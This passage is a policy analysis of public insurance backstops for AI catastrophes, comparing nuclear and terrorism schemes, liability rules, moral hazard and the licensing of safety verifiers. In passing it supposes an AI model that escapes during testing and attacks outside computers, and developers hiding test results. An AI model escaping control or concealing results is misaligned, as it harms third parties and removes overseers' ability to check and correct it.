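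The industry's payments could also arrive slowly, because an owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year. If an accident cost $10 billion, insurance would pay the first $500 million, and the industry would take about four years to pay the rest.

No accident has cost enough to reach the industry's layer, so nobody knows how well it would work. The first layer worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, cover was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the accident eventually cost the insurers about $71 million. Nuclear liability insurance is now cheap. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million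 a year for its $500 million of cover. At that price, insurers would break even, before expenses, if they paid the full limit once in about 450 years.

### The layers proposed for AI

CSIS wants Congress to layer an AI backstop in the same way. It cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private parties bear roughly the first $500 million of a catastrophe's losses, a pool funded by the AI industry covers the next layer, up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and federal money covers losses above that.

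The original report is vaguer. Its text gives $500 million as the size of the first nuclear layer and the low tens of billions as the damage that private markets could bear with some strain. A diagram of layers for AI, the possible source of CSIS's figures, has a note that the proportions are illustrative. The numbers therefore help show the order in which people would pay, but they are not estimates of what developers could afford.

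Suppose the retention is $0.5 billion and the pool is $20 billion. In the earlier example, a payroll company's AI model applied the wrong tax rate and caused $10 million of losses. The same fault would cause $5 billion of losses if it struck 500 similar companies, and $60 billion if it struck 6,000.

| Who pays, in order | $5 billion loss | $60 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Private retention | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
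| Industry pool | $4.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Government | Nothing | $39.5 billion |

The government pays none of the smaller loss and about two thirds of the larger one, assuming a single retention for the whole event. Trout and colleagues do not specify, in their summary or in their chapter on catastrophes, whether each developer would have its own retention. If three developers had contributed to the $60 billion loss and each owed $0.5 billion, the government would still pay $38.5 billion. The government's share would fall much further if the retention applied to each insurer. If 60 insurers lost $1 billion each, they would keep $0.5 billion each, or $30 billion in total, the pool would pay $20 billion and the government would pay $10 billion.

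The AI industry also has far fewer companies to charge than the nuclear scheme has reactors. If five developers shared the $20 billion equally, each would owe $4 billion, about 24 times the maximum an owner can owe for one reactor. If the developer at fault went bankrupt, the other four would owe $5 billion each, or the government would have to cover the missing $4 billion. A plan described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival AI companies pay what the company at fault could not, giving them a reason to watch one another.

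Investors might supply part of the pool. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for extreme AI risks, partly to push developers towards tougher safety standards. But bond investors put up the full amount of cover in advance, so $20 billion of protection would tie up $20 billion. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that outside investors know much less about the risks than developers do.

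*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes using the industry pool for recurring losses that fall short of a catastrophe, with federal reinsurance above it. The pool would gather claims data every year, but several years of heavy ordinary losses could leave it short of money just before a catastrophe.

Many of the people behind the layered plan work for companies that could gain from it. Four of the 37 co-authors work at AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC launched in 2025 with $15 million from investors, and co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that he expected a $500 billion market, more than 100 times Deloitte's forecast for AI insurance in 2032. If the government paid for the worst losses, AIUC could probably reinsure its policies more cheaply, and a rule requiring certification could bring customers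 to its standard.

Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Moody's, which sells catastrophe models. Anthropic and OpenAI each employ one co-author. Both companies would have to pay into the pool but might owe nothing for losses above it. Still, the plan would use industry money before public money, so developers would have to contribute more than under a free federal guarantee.

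### Which losses would count

Congress would have to choose between insuring what developers owe and reinsuring the insurers of the firms that use AI. The nuclear scheme does the first. If Congress copied it without changing liability law, the payroll companies and their customers would bear $58.8 billion of the $60 billion loss. Each of the 6,000 companies had accepted a $200,000 cap on what it could recover from the developer, so together they could claim at most $1.2 billion. The retention would cover $0.5 billion of that and the pool would cover the other $0.7 billion, so the government would pay nothing.

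A nuclear-style scheme therefore needs a law that overrides these caps for catastrophes. Trout and colleagues discuss strict liability, under which the developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless, and exclusive liability, under which victims can sue only one designated company. Exclusive liability makes claims simpler and easier to insure. It could also let a payroll company that had ignored obvious errors for months avoid paying, unless the developer could recover some of the money from it.

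A public scheme could reinsure the insurers of businesses that deploy AI, much as the American terrorism scheme reinsures commercial insurers. This would avoid the need to sue the developer. But if a policy excludes AI losses, the insurer owes nothing for them, and neither would the public reinsurer. Congress would therefore have to require insurers to offer AI cover, or each new exclusion would shrink the backstop. Ordinary American policies already exclude nuclear accidents, but they do so because the Price-Anderson Act covers those losses. Insurers have introduced AI exclusions without a comparable scheme in place.

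The definition of a covered event can leave gaps too. CSIS suggests that the law define a category of "foundation model failure", meaning a failure of a general-purpose model that other companies build on. That would cover the payroll error but not an attack by criminals using a model that worked as its developer intended. Trout and colleagues point out that Mythos changed the risks insurers face because it could do new things, not because it was flawed. After a capability jump of this kind, a scheme limited to failures could exclude the largest losses.

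The pool's payout also depends on whether losses spread over time count as one event. Suppose a model's errors cost firms $100 million a month for nine months. If the law counts them as one event, the loss is $900 million and the pool pays $400 million. If it counts each month separately, every loss is below the retention and the pool pays nothing. But a generous rule for combining losses could let lawyers bundle unrelated errors by the same model into one catastrophe.

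### Certifying an AI event

Few people would dispute which nuclear reactor had failed or when, because each has a fixed site and a licensed operator, and instruments can measure the radiation it releases. An AI failure may be harder to trace. A model can run in thousands of places at once, and its errors may go unnoticed for months. A customer may also have altered the model, connected it to other software or given it bad instructions.

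Investigators would need records of what the model received and what it did. The developer and its customers hold those records, and after a large loss they would probably be suing each other. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers cannot enforce an exclusion for failures of upstream models without suitable logs. The government would need the same evidence to pay claims under a backstop for those failures. Congress could require participants to keep logs as a condition of cover, but that requirement would not apply to companies outside the scheme.

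If the Treasury secretary certified AI events, one accountable person could decide quickly, but the secretary might hesitate to label a popular American product a catastrophe, or might certify a weak case under pressure from ruined businesses. A technical board would probably understand the evidence better but take longer, and many of the people qualified to sit on it have worked for developers. Courts would be slower still. Merck's dispute over the NotPetya attack ended more than six years after the attack, and CSIS fears that a vague trigger would keep a backstop in litigation for its first decade.

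Congress could avoid much of this by having the scheme pay whenever insured losses from any software failure or cyberattack passed a set amount, whether or not AI was involved. Victims would not have to prove what a model had done. But the government would take on more risk, and AI developers could fairly object to funding a pool that paid for an ordinary software company's mistake.

### Who would have to join

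Weil and Trout both favour compulsory insurance for developers, though Trout would limit it to the few frontier developers. If the rule covered every company that builds or adapts a model, regulators would have to track thousands of small firms that could never cause a $60 billion loss. But a newcomer with a model as dangerous as those of today's leaders might pay nothing if the rule covered only those leaders.

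The nuclear scheme shows how awkward such thresholds can be. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay the charges that the rest of the industry owes after an accident. They buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. Several "small modular" reactors above that size can count as one if they share a site. The owner of a plant with six of them could therefore owe $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, while the owner of six full-sized reactors would owe $995.6 million.

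An AI scheme would also have to decide what to count when setting charges. A charge on each model would encourage developers to release one large model instead of several specialised ones, which might expose more customers to the same faults. A charge on each company could encourage a developer to split itself up. A charge on AI revenue would be harder to avoid this way, but it would miss a developer that gives its model away.

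### Price, cap and repayment

A private investor who put up the government's $39.5 billion share of a $60 billion loss and wanted an 8% return would charge about $3.2 billion a year. The government can charge much less because it does not have to set that money aside in advance. If a loss of that size had a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the government's expected cost would be $39.5 million a year. At a 1% chance, it would be $395 million. The government can withstand being wrong about the odds for longer than an insurer can, but someone still has to choose a probability to set the price.

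Trout's 2024 plan for the state as insurer of last resort would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including developers' employees. Because nobody can check a forecast of a catastrophe that has not happened, the survey would use a scoring method meant to make honesty the best strategy. It favours answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. Some of the money from developers' fees would fund safety research. The plan gives developers a clear financial reason to lower their risk every year. Its weakness is that experts can all be honest and still make the same mistake, especially just after a jump in what models can do.

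Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could require something other than money in exchange for its guarantee, such as better security or more openness. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help with weapons or hacking, which no private evaluator could produce.

Fixed sums would soon be out of date. Regulators adjust the nuclear charges for inflation every five years. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish kept doubling every four months, it would double 15 times in that time. The law would need to let an agency revise the layers after a major advance, which would make the scheme less predictable for the companies that pay for it.

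A cap on total payments protects taxpayers but can leave victims short. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) report that in one US government exercise, a hypothetical attack on nuclear plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The terrorism scheme stops paying at $100 billion a year. Without a cap, the government's promise would be more reassuring, but Congress would be accepting a bill of unknown size. A capped scheme also needs a rule about who gets paid first. After a nuclear accident, a federal court must approve a plan of priorities before payments exceed 15% of the funds. An AI scheme could pay injured people before companies that had lost profits.

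To recover its $39.5 billion over ten years, without interest, the Treasury would need to collect $3.95 billion a year. A surcharge on the types of commercial insurance in the terrorism scheme would raise premiums by about 1.2%, so a florist who had never used AI would pay an extra $12 on a $1,000 policy. If the Treasury charged five developers instead, each would owe $790 million a year. That seems fairer, but the developers might already have paid $4 billion each into the pool and lost many of their customers. If they failed, taxpayers would bear the cost anyway.

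### Plans that differ about what to do first

CSIS proposes preparing the backstop now but putting it into effect later. The government would first build a database of AI incidents, with voluntary reporting that protects companies' confidentiality and compulsory reporting for severe incidents. State regulators would compile a national map of what insurers have excluded. Allen thinks that without such data, a backstop would be "authorized in the dark".

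A $20 billion public reinsurance pool for AI catastrophes could be five times too large or too small, and nobody can currently show which. Even a good incident database might reveal little about the catastrophes the pool is meant to cover, because most recorded incidents are ordinary failures. Waiting for better data could also leave a gap in cover, as happened with terrorism insurance after September 11. Congress could first define covered events and grant the power to certify them, then set the dollar amounts later.

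The CSIS paper calls for a backstop like the terrorism scheme in its key judgments but favors Price-Anderson in its detailed recommendation. Allen also writes that private insurers agreed to cover terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents only after a government took on the worst losses. That is not true of pandemics, for which Congress never passed a backstop.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes starting with a mutual insurer through which leading AI companies would cover one another. With its members' money at stake, the mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared research. Dattani, Trout and Kvist all work for AIUC.

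The model for an AI mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by American power companies. It is the only company that sells reactor owners the $1.06 billion of cover they must carry for cleaning up their own sites. Trout and colleagues credit it with a large part in the nuclear industry's self-regulation. They expect an AI mutual to use ordinary insurers' expertise but to get most of its money elsewhere.

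A mutual could start without waiting for Congress, and its inspectors might learn more than any outside insurer. But AI developers compete for customers much more directly than most power companies do, so a developer might hesitate to show a rival's engineers how its newest model had failed. A mutual also helps least when one flaw hits every member, so it could provide the industry's layer of coverage but could not replace the government's.

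Carpenter and colleagues want the government to start by asking insurers what a catastrophe would cost. Since 2016 the Treasury has described a hypothetical terrorist attack each year and asked insurers to estimate their losses. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware shuts down a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate how much of the damage they would pay for and how much the government would.

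The whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so a similar exercise for AI would be cheap. The Treasury might not need a new exercise. Trout and colleagues suggest it could use an AI-enabled attack as the scenario in its existing one, though an accident would not qualify.

This kind of exercise doesn't compensate anyone after a disaster, and it could mislead if the Treasury asked only about insured losses. Suppose a faulty model would cost American firms $60 billion, but insurers had excluded AI from policies covering $50 billion of that. Insurers would correctly report losses of no more than $10 billion, and the danger would look smaller because they had withdrawn cover. The Treasury would also need to ask what insurers would have paid without the exclusions.

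In 2026, China's government announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get, according to CSIS. Four ministries are involved, and the country is building a national system of public risk reserves with the support of state-controlled insurers and provincial trials.

If a country's insurers collected $5 billion a year for AI cover and put 10% of it into a reserve, they would need 40 years to save $20 billion. A state that controls its largest insurers can tell them to keep selling cover while the reserve grows. The US government has no such power. Allen wants it to decide, as the Chinese government has, whether it wants more AI insurance or less, but he does not recommend copying the Chinese system.

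### A faulty model used by thousands of firms

The payroll error is the case best suited to a layered backstop because the loss can be priced, the developer exists, and no single company could pay for all of it. With strict liability and good logs, the scheme could divide $60 billion as the table shows.

Public reinsurance would also have to pay quickly. If developers paid into the pool at the pace of the nuclear charges, they would take more than six years to raise $20 billion. A payroll company with $2 million in annual revenue could not wait that long for $10 million. The Treasury could advance the money and collect from developers later, which would make the government a lender even if the industry eventually paid for the whole loss.

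An error that nobody notices may do more damage than a complete breakdown. Trout and colleagues report that most companies building products on AI models keep a backup from another provider. These companies can switch when a model stops working, but they have no reason to switch while an error, such as a wrong tax rate, goes unnoticed.

Some of the 6,000 companies would be abroad. If foreign firms had suffered $20 billion of the losses and the American scheme excluded them, the losses counted under the scheme would fall to $40 billion and the government's share to $19.5 billion. The foreign firms could still sue the developer, perhaps in courts that did not recognise an American limit on its liability. Nuclear countries have a treaty that deals with part of this problem for nuclear accidents, but there is no equivalent for AI.

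### A criminal attack with no developer to charge

Suppose a gang downloads a free AI model and uses it to lock the computers of 500 companies. The model's developer has closed. The attack costs $5 billion, the same as the smaller payroll loss, but a scheme based on developers' liability might pay nothing, because no developer is left to pay the retention and the companies that fund the pool did not build the model. An attack carried out for money is also unlikely to meet a legal definition of terrorism.

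The victims might not know which model the gang used. An Institute for Law & AI post points out that when an attacker uses AI to find a flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn what part AI played. Nobody could then certify an AI event with much confidence.

The pool could agree to pay for attacks carried out using models that have no solvent owner. British motor insurers do something similar when they jointly compensate people hit by uninsured drivers. But a developer that had spent heavily on keeping criminals from using its own model would then help pay for attacks carried out using a competitor's free one. The companies that publish free models would contribute little or nothing.

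Cyber insurance would handle this attack better, because it pays the victim regardless of which tool the attacker used. A $5 billion loss is also within what Trout and colleagues think private markets can bear, so insured victims might not need government help. They add that insurers will always find criminal misuse hard to price and control, and that insurance cannot replace policing. A backstop that only reinsured insurers would pay nothing to firms without cyber cover, which Jaguar Land Rover reportedly lacked in 2025.

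### A harm that money cannot repair

Some experts and developers worry that AI could help terrorists create a dangerous disease. Trout and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health-related losses in the United States alone. The retention and the pool together would pay about 0.2% of a loss that size. If the government paid the rest, it would have to raise roughly $29,000 per US resident, and most residents would be victims themselves. Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to those who didn't, and too few people would escape a catastrophe this large. Insurance also can't reverse deaths, and nobody would be left to pay if humanity went extinct.

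A public scheme could still affect how likely such harm is. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but think that insuring smaller disasters with related causes might help control the risk. For instance, an insurer that covered thefts of dangerous models would have a reason to inspect how developers guard them, and tighter security would also make the worst outcomes less likely. This helps only if the smaller disasters share causes with the larger ones.

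The part of Price-Anderson that covers contractors at government nuclear facilities relies more on penalties. The government pays for all the harm an accident does to the public, up to $16.6 billion, but it can fine most contractors for breaking safety rules even if no one has been hurt. Contractors' employees and directors can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. A law for AI could impose similar penalties for weak security or hiding test results.

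The nuclear scheme also works alongside a regulator that can refuse to license a reactor. A public reinsurer for AI could refuse to cover a dangerous model, but the developer could still release it unless Congress gave some agency the power to block the release.

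## Whether public cover would make AI developers less careful

A public backstop could make an AI catastrophe more likely by reducing what a developer would lose from one. This moral hazard argument has three premises: public cover lowers the developer's expected loss, the developer responds by taking less care or releasing its models sooner, and no regulator or premium corrects this.

Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, so it would spend up to $50 million a year to halve that chance. If the law caps its liability at $1 billion and the government pays the rest, its expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it would spend only up to $5 million to halve the chance. It would then turn down a $20 million precaution that would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

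The cap could change a release date in the same way. If three more months of testing would halve the chance of the loss but cost $30 million in profit, a developer facing the full $10 billion would wait, while one protected by the cap would release the model at once.

Fines could replace the missing incentive to be careful, but current ones are far too small. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's new AI transparency law limits penalties to $1 million for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For a developer with a 1% chance of that fine each year, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. A regulator that could block a release would have much more influence over developers.

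### Losses the developer could never have paid

Public cover lowers a developer's expected loss only if it covers losses the developer would otherwise have paid. For a judgment-proof developer with $1 billion in assets, halving a 1% risk of disaster is worth $5 million with or without a backstop that starts at $1 billion. The backstop would give victims $9 billion they could not have collected from the developer, without weakening the developer's incentive to be careful.

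If the backstop started at $200 million, it would also cover $800 million that the developer could have paid. Halving the risk would then save the developer only $1 million. For a developer with $20 billion, even a backstop that started at $1 billion would cut the saving from $50 million to $5 million.

The bankruptcy reply therefore works best for developers with less money. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that one company can insure, but that most AI start-ups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed new money from investors. Anthropic now has about $131 billion on hand, so a backstop that started at $1 billion would relieve it of losses it could afford. The reply still holds for even the largest developers when a disaster would bankrupt them.

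A company's owners can also lose more than its assets. Trout discusses work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that bankruptcy costs owners their future profits too. A firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may therefore be more careful than its assets would suggest, while one that mainly fears running out of money before its rivals do may be less careful.

Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, public cover would make developers less careless than the arithmetic implies. But a premium based on risk would also do less to make them careful, and safety would depend more on inspections and on conditions that developers could not pay to avoid.

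Developers may also expect a rescue without any formal scheme, because governments cannot credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse. Economists call the carelessness this encourages charity hazard. If a wealthy developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress would pay everything above $1 billion, halving the risk of a disaster is already worth only about $27.5 million to it. Free public cover would reduce that to $5 million. With a formal scheme, though, Congress could charge for cover and set conditions before a disaster.

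### Retention, fees and recoupment

How much the developer still has to lose depends on the terms of the cover. In the table's example, the developer could afford the full $10 billion loss, the government covers everything above a $1 billion retention, and the developer can halve the 1% chance of a loss.

| Terms of the public cover | What halving the risk is worth to the developer each year |
|---|---|
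| No public cover | $50 million |
| Free, or for a flat fee | $5 million |
| The developer also pays 20% of the loss above $1 billion | $14 million |
| The government later recovers its $9 billion equally from five developers | $14 million |
| The government later recovers all of it from the developer at fault | $50 million |
| The yearly fee equals the government's expected cost, so it falls from $90 million to $45 million | $50 million |

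A higher retention is the simplest remedy because nobody has to measure the risk. If the developer paid the first $4 billion, halving the chance of a disaster would be worth $20 million to it. But a retention that suits a rich developer could bankrupt a small one, so Congress might set it as a share of each company's assets or revenue.

A risk-based fee can restore the full incentive only if the government notices that the chance has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, which loss records could not show for decades. If the government recognised only a fifth of the improvement, it would cut the fee by $9 million, and the precaution would be worth $14 million to the developer.

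Recoupment works best when the government collects from the developer at fault and that developer stays in business long enough to pay. If the government instead adds a surcharge to every business's insurance, as in the US terrorism scheme, the developer's incentive to be careful stays close to $5 million.

If five developers repay the government equally, the one at fault would gain $14 million a year from the precaution and each of its four rivals would gain $9 million. These gains total the full $50 million, but only the developer running the model can take the precaution, so its rivals need a way to inspect its work and press it to act.

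Under a similar arrangement, American nuclear reactor owners have had to share the cost of one another's worst accidents since 1975. The prospect of sharing that cost was not enough to make them police one another effectively. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they did so only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance to their own mutual insurer.

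### What subsidised cover did to care

The nuclear record is hard to interpret. Trout says Congress phased out the government's original promise to indemnify reactor owners because it might discourage care. Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But the industry also set up its own inspectorate after the Three Mile Island accident, and a federal regulator could revoke a plant's licence. Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when the accident happened. The record shows that a subsidised industry can become much safer, but not that the subsidy was harmless.

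A 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, which Trout cites, compared the US terrorism scheme with those in other developed countries and found some evidence of moral hazard among US insurers. This is different from moral hazard among policyholders, such as a landlord dismissing security guards because the government will pay for a bombing. The finding is most relevant to plans to reinsure AI insurers, who might take on too much risk from one model provider if the government covered the worst losses.

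Other studies, also cited by Trout, find that people who buy more insurance against floods and other natural disasters often take more precautions, apparently because worried people do both. Subsidised flood insurance may therefore have encouraged less carelessness than its low prices would suggest. This offers little reassurance about AI developers, since Trout describes technology founders as unusually optimistic and willing to take risks.

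Insurance for fuel tank leaks allows a closer comparison of public and private cover. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that leaks fell by more than 20% after one US state ended its public clean-up fund and left tank owners to buy cover from private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. This is good evidence that cheap public cover can make people less careful, although insurers can inspect a tank and count leaks much more easily than they can judge the chance of an AI catastrophe.

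### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Private insurance also creates moral hazard, so it improves safety only if the insurer does enough to offset that hazard. Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, examined two decades of cyber insurance and found that insurers had done little to reduce their customers' overall risk.

They trace this partly to poor information. Companies have rarely had to report cyberattacks other than breaches of personal data. Insurers usually judge a customer's security from long questionnaires, which can miss whether the customer has set up a safeguard properly. Insurers therefore base most premiums on the customer's revenue or industry. If two hospitals with the same revenue each pay $60,000 in premiums and one spends another $40,000 on better backups, it may get no discount. An insurer that asked harder questions could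 lose customers to a competitor that didn't.

Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing harm. Schwarcz and Wolff report that after an attack, the lawyers an insurer provides sometimes avoid recording which safeguards were in place, because victims could use that record in court. The insurer may pay less, but neither it nor the customer learns how to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, especially since experts agree even less about which AI safeguards work.

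Trout replied in January 2026 that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring controls such as multifactor authentication. Insurers did make basic protections a condition of cover during the ransomware surge, which supports part of this claim. It is less clear that those protections greatly reduced successful attacks, because attackers and defenders were changing their methods at the same time.

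He also argues that crude premiums can help. If an AI developer's premium rises with its revenue, the developer pays more as it deploys its models more widely, which may discourage reckless growth. But careful and careless developers with the same revenue would pay the same premium, so it would give neither a reason to test its models better.

Trout accepts the criticism about lawyers. He wants stricter disclosure rules and would make developers liable for certain catastrophes even if nobody proved they were careless. Insurers would then have less to gain from hiding evidence and more to gain from preventing accidents. His precedent is workers' compensation, which made American employers responsible for workplace injuries from the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery probably explains some of the fall.

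### Why catastrophes might be different

Trout's 2025 framework helps explain why insurers might succeed with AI catastrophes after doing poorly with everyday cyberattacks. An insurer can improve on a customer's precautions only if the customer was taking too little care. A developer whose chatbot invents refund policies loses business, so it already has a reason to fix the fault. But if a model escapes during testing and attacks other people's computers, the victims may never have been customers, and such accidents are too rare for the market to punish carelessness reliably.

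Research on pollution fits this pattern. Trout cites studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution made firms less careful or helped only slightly. Insurance against rare but severe leaks and spills seems to have reduced them.

The size of the policy matters too, because an inspection can cost almost as much for a small customer as for a large one. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. He therefore opposes requiring thousands of AI companies to carry cover of about that size. His narrower proposal would require the leading developers to carry cover with limits of $2 billion or more, including for catastrophes that insurers normally exclude.

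Few insurers would want to sell those policies. Trout expects, based on his conversations with insurers, that cover of a few hundred million dollars would carry premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that very little cover would be available much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That expense gives developers a reason to form the mutual he prefers, which would return any surplus to them.

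Trout would bar developers from using their own captives instead of a mutual. The executives who want to release a model also control their company's captive, so it would be a poor check on them. A mutual's board would answer to several rivals, none of which could control it alone. But courts often judge carelessness by what is normal in an industry, so a mutual covering every leading developer might keep safety standards low to protect its members from lawsuits. Trout recognises this danger for any insurer with a monopoly, which is another reason he favours liability without proof of carelessness.

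Trout and his critics disagree less than they first appear to. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a market with many small customers, while Trout relies heavily on nuclear insurers, who employ engineers to inspect a small number of plants. Trout also notes that Abraham and Schwarcz, who are sceptical of insurers as regulators, accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

Nuclear insurers also priced rare accidents with little data. According to Trout, they estimated in the 1970s that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. AI insurers would find this harder, because a reactor changes little from year to year, while a developer may replace its best model several times before its policy comes up for renewal.

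Cheap public reinsurance could give specialist insurers less reason to inspect AI developers carefully. If an insurer sold a $2 billion policy and the government covered all losses above $500 million, the most the insurer could lose would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. Even without public money, premiums would not reflect the risk of the largest catastrophes, so Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

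### Verification as a condition of cover

The government could cover only developers that had passed an outside safety check. The licensed verification organisations that Allen recommends in the CSIS paper could do the checking.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. A developer could look for the most lenient one, just as banks that sold mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis could shop around among credit-rating agencies for the best rating.

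Allen replies that rating agencies had no supervisor, while a public body would license AI verifiers. Bills in Connecticut and Ohio also ban verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. Fathom, which funded Allen's paper, says the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Weil thinks this brings back the original problem, because spotting lenient verifiers would take the technical expertise the government was trying to hire.

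Licensing discourages verifiers from passing dangerous models only if they expect the government to catch them. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from each of five developers. It may lose $5 million if it fails a client's model, but it would lose all $25 million if it passed a dangerous model and lost its licence. Counting one year's fees, it makes more money by being lenient unless it sees at least a 20% chance of losing its licence. Banning verifiers from owning shares wouldn't remove this incentive, because it comes from the fees.

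A public reinsurer could avoid much of the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers itself and paying them from a common fund. Weil would instead let insurers hire them. He points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when electrical equipment caused fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but the people a faulty product would hurt are usually the manufacturers' own customers, who want the tests to be strict. The victims of an AI disaster may have no such influence over how strictly AI is tested.

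Verification could even make developers less careful if passing it protected them from lawsuits. Ohio's bill would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the kinds of harm the verifier had checked. If that presumption defeated half of all claims, halving the risk in the original example would be worth $25 million to the developer instead of $50 million. The developer would also have more reason to meet the verifier's requirements than to look for dangers the verifier had missed.

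The FRONTIER Act, a bill sent to House committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Weil suggests amending it to connect verification to insurance, so that an insurer would have money at stake in the verifier's judgment.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Counting catastrophes would take too long to show whether public cover makes AI developers less careful. If five developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing one, there would be one about every 20 years. Even if public cover doubled that risk, the difference might not be clear for decades.

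Regulators could instead watch what developers do before and after they get cover: how long they test each model, how much they spend on security, and how often they release a model with known faults. Because the whole industry changes quickly, regulators would need to compare developers with different retentions over the same period. If those with lower retentions cut their testing more, the moral hazard argument would look much stronger.

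A trial could test whether insurers make ordinary businesses safer. Insurers would offer a randomly chosen half of their customers a discount for safeguards that an inspector had confirmed. If 4% of firms normally had a serious AI incident each year and the discount cut that to 2%, a one-year trial would need roughly 1,100 firms in each group to detect the difference reliably. Incident reports would have to be compulsory, because customers might otherwise hide problems to keep the discount. Schwarcz and Wolff want more mandatory reporting, and Trout wants insurers to share standardised incident data.

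A regulator could test Weil's objection by having engineers plant several serious faults in a copy of a model, then having two verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned at random. If verifiers chosen by developers missed or excused many more faults than those assigned at random, licensing would not have solved the problem.
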